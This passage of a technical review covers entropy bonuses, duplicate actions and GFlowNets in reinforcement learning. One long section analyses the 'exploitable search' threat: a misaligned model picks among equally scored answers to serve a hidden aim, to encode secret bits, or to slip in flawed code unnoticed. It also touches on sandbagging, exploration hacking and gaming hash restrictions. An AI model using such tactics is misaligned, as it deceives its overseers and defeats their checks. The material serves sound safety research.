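where η(s,a) is the total probability of all other actions that lead to the same next state. Under a uniform choice among the ten actions above, each harmful action now earns 0.11 nats instead of 2.30, while the safe one still earns 2.30. The bonus therefore pushes the policy toward the safe action until the two outcomes are equally likely.

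Calculating η directly would require a model that predicts the effect of every action. Baram and colleagues avoid this by training a network to infer which action was taken from the states before and after a step. The network cannot tell interchangeable actions apart, so it divides its probability among them. If it assigns probability q to the action the agent took, then log(q/π) equals the corrected bonus. In environments with random transitions, the entropy of the next state also includes the environment's noise. Their method leaves that part out because it is hard to estimate and of little use for control.

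One experiment tested the idea in a grid of four rooms, where the agent started at the bottom right and received a reward of 1 for reaching the top left within 100 steps. It had one action each for up, left and down, but n copies of "right". With n = 35, a uniform policy moves right 92% of the time and left less than 3%. As n grew, SAC stopped reaching the goal and wandered near its starting point, while the corrected version still reached the goal. On simulated robots, the correction helped considerably when rewards were rare and made little difference when they were frequent. A related method for agents without an entropy bonus also raised scores in Atari games, especially when the agent could choose among all sequences of two moves, many of which have the same effect.

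The correction compares only the next states and treats any difference between them as a difference in outcome, so two deletion commands that leave different timestamps in a log would count as distinct. Which actions are redundant can also change during a task, since two actions may have the same effect in one state and different effects in another. *No Prior Mask* (2023), which compares a later method with that of Baram and colleagues, includes tasks where this happens.

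*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) reports how much entropy fell on redundant actions in ordinary training runs using PPO and a small entropy bonus. The agents played eight video games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Each game offers 15 actions, but only between 4 and 11 of them have distinct effects, and between 32% and 66% of the measured entropy lay on actions with identical effects. This measures H(A|O) directly, though only for eight games and short training runs.

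Splitting probability among duplicate actions can also hide what a policy favours. Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions in three games and found that the most probable single action fell outside the most probable group on 38% of steps in one game, 61% in another and 73% in the third. But making the agent always act from the most probable group did not raise its score above random play, so duplicates were not the main reason it did badly when it stopped choosing at random.

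### More actions, stronger regularization

The number of actions matters even when none of them are duplicates. The maximum entropy over n actions is log n, so at the same temperature the agent can get a larger bonus in states with more choices, such as the open hall in the cleaning robot's example. In the simplest example in *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024), the agent can finish at once or first enter a state with n equally good exits. That state has a soft value of α log n, so the agent finishes at once with probability 1/(n + 1). With nine exits, it takes the detour 90% of the time.

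As in the five-node example, the bonus can keep an agent from finishing its task. Mohammadpour and colleagues tested a grid with d dimensions, where each action moves the agent one step forward or backward along one dimension and each step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches the far corner. At a temperature of 0.4, the time to reach the corner became very large once d exceeded 6, because the bonus for moving at random then exceeds the penalty. There are 2d actions, so the bonus can be as high as 0.4 ln(2d) per step, which is 0.99 for d = 6 and 1.06 for d = 7.

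Their first fix divides the temperature α in each state by the range of possible entropy values. With n discrete actions, this gives a temperature of α/log n, so the largest possible bonus is α per step, however many actions there are. In the detour example, the agent then finishes at once a third of the time for any n. In a simulated drug-design task, where an agent builds molecules from fragments, the algorithm had a higher median reward throughout training with the fix than without it. In simulated robot tasks with a fixed temperature, the fix improved the reward in many cases and did not reduce it in the others.

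The second fix applies to software that adjusts the temperature to hold entropy at a target. It sets the target a fixed fraction of the way from the lowest reasonable entropy to the highest possible entropy, so that the target is always attainable within a state. The recommended fraction is 0.77.

Neither fix removes the problem of duplicates. When all ten actions in the nine-to-one example are available in one state, their rewards are equal, so changing the temperature has no effect and the agent still does harm 90% of the time. If the agent first chooses between harm and safety, and then among nine ways of doing harm, the first fix lowers the rate from 90% to 67%. The agent still gets a bonus for entering the state where it chooses among the nine harmful actions.

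### Continuous actions and their units

For a continuous action such as a torque, the entropy also depends on the unit of measurement. Multiplying every action by a positive constant c stretches its probability density over a range c times as wide, and

H(cA) = H(A) + log c.

A torque that varies uniformly between −1 and 1 newton metres has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In newton centimetres, the same torque ranges from −100 to 100 and has an entropy of ln 200, or 5.30 nats, although the robot moves exactly as before. One therefore cannot tell how varied the robot's behaviour is from an entropy of 5.30 nats without knowing the unit of torque.

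At a fixed temperature, the extra log c acts like the constant α log n discussed earlier and affects the best policy only if the agent can change the length of the episode. The unit also matters if the software adjusts the temperature to reach a fixed entropy. SAC's usual target is minus the number of action dimensions, which is −1 nat for a single joint. If the action ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, the highest possible entropy is ln 0.2, or −1.61 nats, so no policy can reach the target and the temperature rises without limit. Mohammadpour and colleagues observed this failure in their tests, and the very high temperatures prevented the agent from learning. Their own target adapts to the range of the action, though they do not claim that it is fully independent of the action's scale.

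Redefining the action as a quantity that is not proportional to the old one also changes how the maximum-entropy policy behaves. Suppose an agent sets a vehicle's speed between 0 and 100 km/h, and every speed earns the same reward. If the action is the speed itself, the maximum-entropy policy drives faster than 50 km/h half the time. If the action is kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, the policy does so 75% of the time. The available speeds are the same, but high speeds take up more of the energy scale than of the speed scale, just as the harmful outcome took up more of the list of commands.

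Penalizing divergence from a reference policy avoids the dependence on units, because changing the units of an action rescales both policies' densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. It also removes the advantage an outcome gets from duplicate actions, provided that the reference policy divides the outcome's probability among them. Someone then has to decide how likely each outcome should be under the reference policy, whereas with an entropy bonus the layout of the action space determines this weighting.

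### Many paths to the same result

In tasks with several steps, duplicates can arise even if every action in every state has a different effect. Two sequences of actions may simply end in the same place. When the environment is deterministic and there is no discounting, the best maximum-entropy policy follows each complete path with probability proportional to exp(total reward/α). If the reward r(x) depends only on the end result x, and n(x) paths lead to it, then

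π*(x) ∝ n(x) exp(r(x)/α).

The end result gains α log n(x), for the same reason that an outcome with n equivalent actions gains α log n. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, give an example with three small molecules, one of which an agent can assemble in two orders. If all three have the same reward, the policy produces the molecule with two assembly orders half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

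The number of paths can grow very quickly with the number of steps. If the agent can take the steps in any order, a result that requires ten different steps has 10! (about 3.6 million) paths, and one that requires five has 120. If both results earn the same reward and steps cost nothing, the policy chooses the ten-step result more than 99.99% of the time. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) point out in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* that larger molecules become exponentially more likely than smaller ones for this reason alone. The bias does not arise when all results have the same number of paths, as when an agent fills in a fixed number of blanks in any order.

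Bengio and colleagues introduced *generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, to sample each result x in proportion to a positive reward R(x), regardless of how many paths lead to it. The flow is like water in a network of pipes. It enters at the starting state, divides and merges on the way, and leaves at each finished result in the amount R(x). At every state in between, inflow must equal outflow. A neural network learns these flows, and the agent picks each action with a probability equal to its share of the current state's outflow. In the example with three molecules, each has an outflow of 1, so the molecule with two paths receives half a unit through each, and all three molecules have a probability of one third.

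It seemed at first that this required a method separate from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, proved that the two coincide if one corrects the reward. The correction uses a *backward policy* P_B(s|s′), which assigns a probability to each state s that could have come just before s′. At temperature 1, each step from s to s′ earns an additional reward of log P_B(s|s′), which is zero or negative. Multiplying the backward probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path among all those that lead to x. These probabilities add up to 1, so

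π*(x) ∝ Σ_paths exp(r(x)/α) P_B(path|x) = exp(r(x)/α).

At other temperatures α, the additional reward must be α log P_B(s|s′). If the backward policy makes all n(x) paths to x equally likely, this lowers each path's total reward by α log n(x), which cancels the unwanted bonus. Deleu and colleagues extended the proof to tasks that also give intermediate rewards.

The correction has held up in experiments. Tiapkin and colleagues applied a corrected maximum-entropy algorithm to a molecule-building task with about 10^16 states. The probabilities it learned followed the reward more closely than those of two established GFlowNet methods and about as closely as those of a third. Deleu and colleagues compared matching pairs of algorithms on six sets of evolutionary trees. For one pair, the two algorithms' correlations between the reward and the logarithm of the learned probability differed by at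 most 0.04 on each set. These correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, so even with a correct objective, a learned policy can remain some way from its target.

An algorithm can correct only for duplicates that it recognizes. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024) describes a graph with three interchangeable nodes, where attaching a new node to any of them produces the same graph. Standard training treats these as three different actions and makes the flow three times too large. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025) removes this bias by multiplying the reward of a finished graph by its number of symmetries. Graphs have an exact definition of when two results are the same. Deleu and colleagues also assume a deterministic environment in their proofs, and they report no consensus on how to extend the guarantee to random environments when several paths lead to one result.

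The correction is exact but has limited value as a safety measure. In the nine-to-one example, it lowers the rate of harm from 90% only to 50%, because the reward is still the same for both outcomes. If the nine harmful actions each lead to a different harmful outcome, the correction leaves the rate at 90%.

### One path per string, many strings per meaning

A language model writes from left to right without revising, so only one sequence of choices leads to any given string of tokens. Deleu and colleagues and Tiapkin and colleagues both treat this as a special case. Every partial string has exactly one predecessor, so the backward probability is 1 and the additional reward is log 1, or zero. Maximum-entropy training and a GFlowNet then have the same target distribution, in which each string's probability is proportional to exp(r/α).

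But readers care about what an answer means or what a program does, and many strings can share a meaning. If n(m) strings express the meaning m and all earn the same reward r, the probability of that meaning is proportional to n(m) exp(r/α). The meaning therefore again gets a bonus of α log n(m), which the correction for paths does not remove because it treats each string as a separate outcome. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar problem in chemistry, where a standard notation can write the same molecule as several different strings.

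Suppose a model can recommend either of two plans that score equally well. Describing the first takes ten phrases and describing the second takes twenty, and each phrase has two equally good wordings. The first plan has 2^10 (1,024) descriptions and the second has 2^20 (about a million). The maximum-entropy optimal policy recommends the second plan 99.9% of the time because there are more ways to describe it.

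Token entropy also fails to distinguish variation in meaning from variation in wording. Its sum over the tokens in an answer, averaged over the model's answers, equals the entropy of the whole string, which is the entropy of the meaning plus the entropy of the wording given the meaning. A model that always recommends the second plan but varies all twenty phrases has 13.9 nats of entropy, while one that alternates evenly between the two plans in fixed wording has 0.69.

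Correcting for this would require subtracting α log n(m) from the reward of each answer, but no one can list all the strings that share a meaning m. Whether two answers mean the same thing also often depends on the purpose. Two pieces of advice may be equivalent for someone who wants a working program but very different for someone checking it for security flaws.

Researchers have nevertheless used GFlowNet training to encourage variety in language models. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a target that gives each complete response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to exp(β r(x,y)), where β corresponds to 1/α. *GFlowRL* (2026), a later effort to scale up this approach, also works with complete responses. Zhu and colleagues report substantially more diverse solutions to mathematics problems than with standard methods, and accuracy 10.0% higher on average than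 with GRPO, a widely used relative of PPO. Training on whole responses can therefore increase the variety of solutions, even though its target does not distinguish a new solution from a new wording.

In training, Zhu and colleagues use a version of the target that also multiplies exp(β r) by the response's probability under the original model. The total weight of all the wordings of a meaning is then exp(β r) times the original model's total probability for that meaning, so having many wordings is no longer an advantage in itself. If two meanings earn the same reward, the target preserves the original model's odds between them. A model that recommended the harmful one of two equally rewarded plans 90% of the time before training would still do so at this optimum. Zhu and colleagues also divide the log-probabilities by the length of the response to keep training stable, so their final objective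 departs somewhat from this target.

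## Analysis of a threat: a model that chooses among equally good answers

So far it has not mattered why a policy favours one of several equally rewarded answers, but a misaligned model might favour some of them on purpose. Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) analysed this threat in *Unexploitable search* in May 2025 and called it the *exploitable search problem*.

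Their post belongs to a sequence that Hilton (2025) introduced in *UK AISI Alignment Team*. The sequence is about training honest systems through *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, debate, in which a second highly capable system points out flaws in the first one's output. Pfau and Irving ask what could still go wrong if oversight succeeds and every answer scores well. They focus on low-stakes tasks, where no single bad answer is a catastrophe, because harm can still build up over many answers.

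Suppose a team asks a model for advice twenty times during a project. Each question has two equally good answers, one of which slightly favours a misaligned model's hidden aim. A model that chooses at random gives the favourable answer about ten times, and has about a one in a million chance of giving it all twenty times. A misaligned model can give it every time, and a grader who looks at one answer at a time has no reason to mark it down. Randomness helps much less if a single answer can cause the harm, since the random model gives that answer half the time.

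### A hidden objective and a hidden channel

Let x be a query, y an answer and R(x, y) the visible reward, a number between 0 and 1. Finding the best answer to every query is usually infeasible, so Pfau and Irving use as their benchmark a model A* whose average reward is near the best achievable. They then suppose that the model has one of two further goals.

The first is a *hidden objective*, where the model chooses among well-scoring answers to maximize a secret reward S. The second is a *hidden information channel*, where the model holds extra bits z unrelated to the query and encodes them in its choice of answer. If a query has eight equally good answers, the choice among them can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

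A solution must block one of these goals while keeping the average reward within a small ε of A*'s. Without the reward condition, a model that refused every request would count as a solution.

Pfau and Irving care mostly about the hidden objective, but any statement of it has to mention S, which the designers do not know. The channel version does not mention S. They argue that ruling out the channel roughly rules out the hidden objective too, because a model that cannot use its choice of answer to send information will find it hard to use that choice for anything else. For example, a model that can write either flawed or sound code at will could use the difference to send one bit. The argument requires showing that the model *could not* send information. Observing that it sends none is not enough, because a model that always picks the flawed version sends no information by its choice but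 still fully achieves its hidden aim.

### What the optimum would achieve

At the maximum-entropy optimum, the visible reward alone determines the probability of each answer to a given query. The answer is therefore independent of z, so the channel has zero capacity. GFlowNets have the same property at their optimum. A hidden objective has no effect either, because answers that serve S appear only in proportion to their share of the good answers. That share can still be large, as in the earlier example with nine harmful actions and one safe one.

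Pfau and Irving's first objection to relying on this optimum is that a model probably can't reach it. Finding one good program is much easier than sampling evenly from all of them. Suppose a programmer must first choose between a design that leads to 1,000 good programs and one that leads to 10. To give every good program the same probability, a model must pick the first design 99% of the time, so it needs to know roughly how many good programs each early decision leads to. This count enters the softmax formula through the normalizing sum Z.

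Experience with GFlowNets supports the objection to some extent. *Stable-GFlowNet*, a paper on finding diverse attacks against language models, says these methods are notorious for unstable training and for mode collapse, in which a model settles on a few kinds of answer. It proposes comparing answers in pairs, which removes the need to estimate Z during training. These problems show that training often falls short of the optimum, but the shortfall may be avoidable.

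### Sixty bits of names and one bit of safety

Their second objection is that, short of the optimum, a model can raise its entropy just by varying names, and some arithmetic shows how serious the problem is. Suppose a program has twenty variables, and each can take any of eight equally suitable names. Choosing the names at random contributes

20 × log₂ 8 = 60 bits

of entropy. The program also comes in a flawed and a sound version that earn the same reward, and a choice between two versions contributes at most one bit. The maximum is therefore 61 bits.

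| Names | Version | Entropy (bits) | Flawed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Always flawed | 60 | 100% |
| Random | Always sound | 60 | 0% |
| Random | Either, with equal probability | 61 | 50% |
| Fixed | Either, with equal probability | 1 | 50% |
| Fixed | Always sound | 0 | 0% |

A model that always writes the flawed version can reach 98% of the maximum entropy, while one that always writes the sound version with fixed names has zero entropy.

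An entropy target helps only if it is almost at the maximum. The fraction that Mohammadpour and colleagues recommend for other tasks, 77%, would give a target of 47 bits, which the model could meet by choosing sixteen names at random, for 48 bits. Only a target above 60 bits affects the choice of version. At 60.5 bits, the model must write each version at least 11% of the time. But if the designers have overlooked a twenty-first variable, the names alone can supply 63 bits, and the target no longer restricts the choice.

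A bonus at a fixed temperature does somewhat better, because it still rewards the last bit of entropy after the names have become random. Moving from always choosing the flawed version to an even split between the two versions adds 0.69α to the objective, out of a total bonus of up to 42.3α. A reward difference of the same size between the versions, or an error in training, can easily outweigh this incentive. If software adjusts the temperature to meet an entropy target, the incentive fades, because the temperature falls once the names have pushed entropy above the target.

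High entropy does limit the hidden channel. If the model chooses among N good answers, and its choice still has H bits of entropy when z is fixed, the answer can carry at most log₂ N − H bits about z. For a model with 60 of the possible 61 bits of entropy, the limit is one bit per program, which is just enough to select the flawed version every time.

A model loses more entropy by choosing programs with a rarer flaw, though not very much more. If one good program in 1,024 contains the flaw, a model that always chooses such a program loses 10 bits. In a long program with 1,000 bits of harmless choice, that is 1% of the maximum. A designer would have to know the maximum very precisely to notice the loss.

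### A game between two players

Pfau and Irving propose replacing the entropy term with a game, an idea they credit to David Dalrymple. Alice is the model in training and Bob is her opponent. One player's gain is the other's loss, and a round has four moves:

1. Given a query, Bob chooses a classifier, a rule that labels some answers "evil", and does not show it to Alice.
2. Alice gives an answer.
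3. If the classifier does not label her answer evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob must produce an answer that scores about as well and that the classifier accepts. He wins if he can, and otherwise Alice wins.

"Evil" is only a label, because Bob may choose a classifier that has nothing to do with harm. The fourth move stops him from winning by rejecting every answer, or every answer that scores well.

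Suppose a query has four good answers, A, B, C and D. If Alice always gives A, Bob can choose a classifier that accepts only B, and he wins every round. If she picks one of the four at random with equal probability, his best option is to accept only one answer, and she wins a quarter of the time.

With N good answers and unlimited computing power, in equilibrium Bob picks one good answer at random and accepts only that one, while Alice chooses evenly among all N. If Alice gives some answer less often than the others, Bob can accept only that answer, and her chance of winning drops below 1/N. If Bob accepts some answer more often than the others, Alice can give it every time and win more than 1/N of the time. Alice therefore has to spread her answers evenly, even if no one knows what her hidden objective might be.

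Pfau and Irving start with the modest goal of reducing the probability of a bad answer to one half. At equilibrium, the model chooses evenly among high-scoring answers, so this probability depends on what fraction of those are bad. They therefore assume *symmetric solutions*, meaning that near every bad answer there is a good one with similar visible reward. This would hold if every bad answer were a good answer with a few subtle flaws that someone could remove without lowering the score much.

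The assumption is too weak to guarantee a good answer at least half the time. A program with three places where a flaw could occur has eight versions, one sound and seven flawed. All seven flawed versions are near the same sound one, so an even choice among the eight produces a flaw seven times in eight. The guarantee requires each bad answer to have a good neighbour of its own. Pfau and Irving say they have not yet formally defined "near". A suitable definition could include this requirement, but it would then exclude many ordinary programs.

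### What the game adds to an entropy bonus

Pfau and Irving concede that with unlimited computing power the equilibrium of their game is the same as the maximum-entropy optimum. Away from equilibrium, the unrestricted game can be very weak. In the example with variable names there are 2^61 good programs, so Alice wins one round in 2^61 at equilibrium. If she always writes flawed programs, Bob can accept just one sound program, and she never wins. Her hidden aim therefore lowers her chance of winning by only about one in two billion billion, a difference no training process could detect.

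The game becomes stronger if Bob is limited to two classifiers, one that accepts sound programs and one that accepts flawed programs. Alice now loses every round against the first if she always writes flawed programs, whereas writing sound and flawed programs equally often wins half the time. Variable names no longer matter, because neither classifier depends on them.

Pfau and Irving suggest using short prompts to obtain a small set of general-purpose classifiers. Bob writes a prompt, and a language model computes the probability of Alice's answer with and without it. If the prompt lowers the probability, the answer counts as evil. With the prompt "this program checks its inputs", for instance, a program that doesn't check them would probably count as evil. A conversation between the two players would make training harder, but this method doesn't need one because Bob only has to compare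 probabilities.

This could make the problem far smaller, because there are 2^1024 possible answers of 1,024 bits but only 1,024 prompts of 10 bits. If prompts can describe every property relevant to safety in a length that grows only with the logarithm of the answer's length, Pfau and Irving expect training to converge exponentially faster than with an entropy penalty on tokens. Training would be faster because it would ignore irrelevant choices, such as an arbitrary renaming of twenty variables, which no short prompt can describe. This depends on the unproven assumption that short prompts can distinguish all harmful answers from the rest.

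They also expect players with limited computing power to be easier to study in a game, for example by restricting Bob to classifiers below a certain complexity. But the second player brings a new risk. If Alice and Bob share a misaligned goal, they might cooperate in *exploration hacking*, which means withholding certain answers so that training never reinforces them.

### Why a random hash does not work

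Computer scientists often remove freedom of choice by requiring a solution to pass a random test. A *hash function* turns any text into a string of k bits that looks random. If designers accept only answers whose hash is all zeros, about one good answer in 2^k survives. They could raise k until the average reward starts to fall. By then the model would have almost no choice left, and the value of k would show roughly how many good answers there were.

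Finding an answer that passes takes about 2^k attempts. In the example with 61 bits of choice, removing nearly all of it would take about 2.3 × 10^18 attempts, or 73 years at a billion attempts per second. Pfau and Irving expect k to reach the thousands in practical applications, and they know of no efficient method for values that large.

A smaller k is feasible but gives little protection. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a later research agenda, notes that a model could keep rewording its preferred solution until the text passes. At k = 20 this takes about a million attempts, and of the 2^60 ways to name the variables in the flawed program, about 2^40 would pass. Like token entropy, the hash does not distinguish a change of wording from a change of substance. UK AISI also warns that a model could deliberately do worse under a restriction so that designers leave it more freedom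 than they intended. A model could do this if designers set k by raising it until the reward falls.

### Objections in the comments

The comments under *Unexploitable search* dispute both the description of the threat and the proposed remedy. One commenter objected to the example of a model that gives sound advice on experiments but doesn't mention what the team has overlooked, classing this as *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. If a judge could recognize the omission, an answer without it would score higher in a side-by-side comparison, so the two answers would not be equally good. The commenter considered the central case to be an answer that does well on everything anyone can check while very subtly pursuing a side aim.

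The authors replied that two cases still differ from sandbagging. In one, a model can easily find a harmful solution, but no one can easily find an argument that would show people the harm. In the other, each step looks harmless, and the damage comes from a combination of steps that no reviewer sees together. The commenter accepted that such cases could exist but maintained that the example as written was sandbagging. The objection narrows the threat to flaws that a judge could not recognize even with good oversight. Randomization would still be useful there, since Bob's classifiers can force Alice to spread her answers even if no one can tell which ones are harmful.

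#### Flipped classifiers

A more damaging objection is that if Bob's small set of classifiers includes one that accepts only harmless answers, it presumably includes the opposite classifier as well. If Alice were always harmless, Bob would choose that opposite classifier and win every round. Training would then push her toward giving harmful answers half the time, even though she had started with none. The commenter saw no way to reduce that rate from one half to near zero.

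The authors first replied that they expected nearly all answers to be good if answers were sampled ideally, in proportion to reward. "Always be nice" would then be close to the equilibrium, and "always be evil" far from it. They thought the symmetric-solutions assumption had obscured this. The commenter answered that the reply relied on the full maximum-entropy optimum, which the restricted classifiers were supposed to make unnecessary.

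A second reply argued that classifiers related to safety would be a tiny minority of those available to Bob. He would mostly pick structural properties that a harmless Alice rarely produces, such as drawing on a particular paper. If Alice were devious, he would pick classifiers that rarely accept answers serving her aim, so she could not keep pursuing it across problems. The reply also argued that opposites would not matter much, because Bob does better with narrow classifiers than with broad ones.

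Suppose, for example, that a program can have any of ten designs, and each design has a sound and a flawed version. If Bob has ten structural classifiers, one for each design, Alice does best by using each design a tenth of the time. A harmless Alice can do this while writing only sound programs, but a devious Alice can also do it while writing only flawed ones. If Bob instead has twenty classifiers, one for each version of each design, Alice's best strategy is to use all twenty versions equally, so half her programs are flawed whether she began as harmless or devious. The narrower classifiers therefore make a devious Alice write fewer flawed programs, but they also make a harmless Alice start writing them.

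The reply works better when each hidden aim requires a different kind of answer. If Bob has a classifier for each of ten such kinds, no single aim can account for more than a tenth of Alice's answers, though all the harmful kinds together may still account for a large share. The authors distinguished three levels of safety. They thought it fairly realistic to make Alice cover most reasonable answers, or to keep her from consistently serving one aim. The third, keeping the total probability of harm low, would require many classifiers that accept only harmless answers, and they doubted that prompts would provide these for flaws in code. On this last point they largely agreed with the commenter.

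#### Divergence from a careful human

The same commenter preferred a KL penalty with careful human work as the reference. A person would take over at various points in the model's answers and continue each one as effectively and safely as possible. A second model would learn to imitate these continuations, and training would penalize the first model for diverging from the imitator. This would discourage choices that a careful person would rarely make, and the commenter expected many harmful choices to be among them. More generally, the commenter argued for rewarding any measure that correlates with harmless answers and also narrows the range of solutions. Designers who have such a measure can use it directly, without an adversarial game.

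The authors at first welcomed a KL penalty as an addition but said that it too measures the action space and so shares the problems of an entropy penalty. The commenter replied that it shares them no more than the game does. The authors then withdrew their remark, realizing they had misunderstood the proposal. They raised other concerns instead, saying that the method limits a model to roughly human ability and requires people to keep supplying continuations during training. They did not want to assume either for very advanced AI research. They said they could imagine preferring the method if capable people were cheaply available.

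The variable-name example suggests that each side was partly right. Suppose a careful programmer writes the flawed version 1% of the time. A model that always writes it diverges from the programmer by at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats, so its penalty is at least 4.6α. Under the uniform reference implied by an entropy bonus, the penalty for the same choice would be only 0.69α. More importantly, if both versions earn the same reward, the model would do best by writing the flawed one 1% of the time, compared with 50% under the entropy bonus.

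A KL penalty still adds up all departures from the reference policy, whether or not they matter. If designers allow a divergence of 20 nats per program so that the model can improve on human work, the model can use 4.6 of them on the flaw. An entropy target has the same weakness, but a KL penalty with a good reference penalizes harmful choices heavily and harmless human habits not at all.

That advantage depends on the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to a learned imitator does not guarantee staying close to the person it imitates. In unfamiliar situations, a Bayesian imitator gives some probability to actions that the person would never take, and a reinforcement learner can exploit this. If the imitator gives such an action a probability of 0.1%, the penalty for always taking it is 6.9α, whereas the penalty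 would be infinite if the real person were the reference. The paper proposes an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which again requires people to be available. The commenter likewise rejected an ordinary pretrained model as the reference, because it might have misaligned aims or be much less capable than people.

### The missing test

One commenter asked how close the proposal was to restraining a mildly superhuman system. The authors replied that the remaining distance was hard to measure, but they described an experiment to test the method. Researchers would train a model to imitate code with vulnerabilities, then train it further with the game. The authors would be fairly confident that the method was useful if the rate of vulnerable code returned to normal after a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of bad examples. They also wanted a direct comparison with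 KL penalties, and the post promised an evaluation protocol and datasets.

No such test appears to have been published by October 2026. UK AISI's August 2025 agenda, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, lists questions on which the institute knew of no earlier work, including how well GFlowNets, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, KL penalties and diversity games work against exploitable search. The institute also asked for a simple benchmark that would reveal the problem. None of the titles of Pfau's posts between then and June 2026 indicates a result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's methods for testing whether frontier models sabotage research, but these tests examine how existing models behave and cannot show whether training with the game, or with an entropy bonus, would change that behaviour.

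## Experiments in simulated control

Researchers have used small grids and simulated robots to test the older hope that an entropy bonus makes an agent robust to disturbance, which is much easier to test than protection against a hidden aim. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest supporting results. It examines whether an agent avoids a set of failure states, such as having fallen over, when noise disturbs its actions, whereas the robustness theorem discussed earlier concerns the reward that the agent still earns.

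### Keeping safe moves available

A state is *viable* if some policy could avoid failure from there forever. A car that is too close to a wall to brake in time is not viable, even though it has not crashed yet. An action is viable if it leads to a viable state. A safe policy chooses only among viable actions, so

H(π(·|s)) ≤ log(number of viable actions in s).

On a grid with four moves, this limit is ln 4 (1.39 nats) on an open square and ln 3 (1.10 nats) on a square where one move leads over a cliff. An agent that counts future entropy therefore has a reason to avoid the edge. Avoiding it means favouring some moves over others on squares further back, which lowers the agent's entropy there and gives it a weaker reason to avoid those squares too. The effect fades with distance from the edge.

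Massiani and colleagues computed the optimal policies for a small grid with a cliff in the three middle squares of the bottom row. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and loses 1 per step until it reaches the right-hand column. In one version, a fence blocks moves over the edge. As the temperature rose, the most probable path ran further from the cliff and took longer. When entropy was the only objective, the most probable path from the left led to the top left corner instead of crossing the grid, although the agent could have moved at random forever in the right-hand column.

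They propose the discounted sum of future entropy as a measure of how robust a safe policy is, and they prove that this sum never falls as the temperature rises. They do not prove that a policy with a higher sum withstands more noise, but they test this in experiments on two simulated robots. The first is a pendulum that starts upright and fails if it tips past 90°. Its reward is highest at 40°, an angle from which its motor is too weak to recover. The second is Hopper, a one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward and staying upright.

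Massiani and colleagues trained 25 SAC agents without noise at each temperature. They then ran each agent for 100 episodes with uniform random noise added to every action. The table gives the average share of episodes without a failure.

| Robot | Largest noise, relative to the strongest command | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% | 45% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
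| Pendulum | 80% | 0% | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 0% | 42% | 63% | 61% |
| Hopper | 0% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Hopper | 50% | 31% | 54% | 92% | 83% |
| Hopper | 100% | 0% | 14% | 42% | 48% |

The pendulum result arose because, at higher temperatures, the agent held the pendulum closer to upright, where it had more room for error, even though this lowered its reward. Hopper's results are less regular. At α = 1.0, agents failed in 11% of episodes even without noise, and at half-strength noise the success rates of individual agents had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. Some of the agents trained at high temperatures had learned to stand still instead of hopping, which was robust but earned only the reward for staying upright.

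In these noise tests, the agents always took their most probable action. Massiani and colleagues point out that engineers often deploy policies this way. The results therefore show that training with entropy can produce a robust deterministic controller, but they provide little evidence about the safety of an agent that keeps acting at random after training.

### Penalties for failure

Most training environments don't prevent the agent from failing, so the designer subtracts a penalty from the reward when it does. Without an entropy bonus, a large enough finite penalty makes the best policy safe. Adding the bonus makes the best policy a softmax, which gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty can make it completely safe. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty still pushes the probability of each unviable action below any chosen level, and that beyond a finite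 threshold the most probable action is always safe.

Suppose an agent at the edge of the cliff has four moves that are equally good except for a penalty of 5α for stepping off, where α is the temperature. It steps off 0.22% of the time, so it has about a 20% chance of stepping off at least once in a hundred steps at the edge. If the designer raises the temperature tenfold without changing the penalty, the penalty equals only 0.5α at the new temperature, and the agent has a 17% chance of stepping off at each step. Massiani and colleagues also found on the grid that a high enough temperature overcomes any fixed penalty. A higher temperature therefore makes the agent stay farther from the edge only if the penalty rises with it.

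The required penalty also depends on how long the agent takes to fail after a fatal mistake. With the grid's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty that arrives 50 steps after the mistake is discounted to a thirteenth of its nominal size. An earlier signal reduces the penalty needed, but designing one requires knowing how to recognize the mistake.

It also matters whether failure ends the episode. On the unfenced grid, an agent that fell off the cliff stayed there and still collected the full entropy bonus, since all four moves remained available and had the same effect. In the pendulum and Hopper tests, failure ended the episode, so the agent lost all future bonuses. Massiani and colleagues note that this loss acts as an extra penalty that grows with the temperature. (They give Hopper's explicit penalty as 500 in one place and 300 in another.) Part of the protection in these tests therefore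 came from the bonuses the agent would lose by failing.

### When success ends the episode

The same interest works against the designer if the episode ends when the agent succeeds. At α = 0.1, an agent choosing evenly among four actions collects 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.139 per step. With γ = 0.99, doing so forever is worth

0.139 / (1 − 0.99) = 13.9.

A goal that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode is worth less than the entropy bonus from continuing to act, so the agent does better to wander wherever it has room to avoid the goal. The goal is worth more only if the temperature is below about 0.072. A time limit on training episodes does not necessarily help because, as Yu and colleagues explain, standard practice treats the limit as an interruption and estimates values as though the episode had continued.

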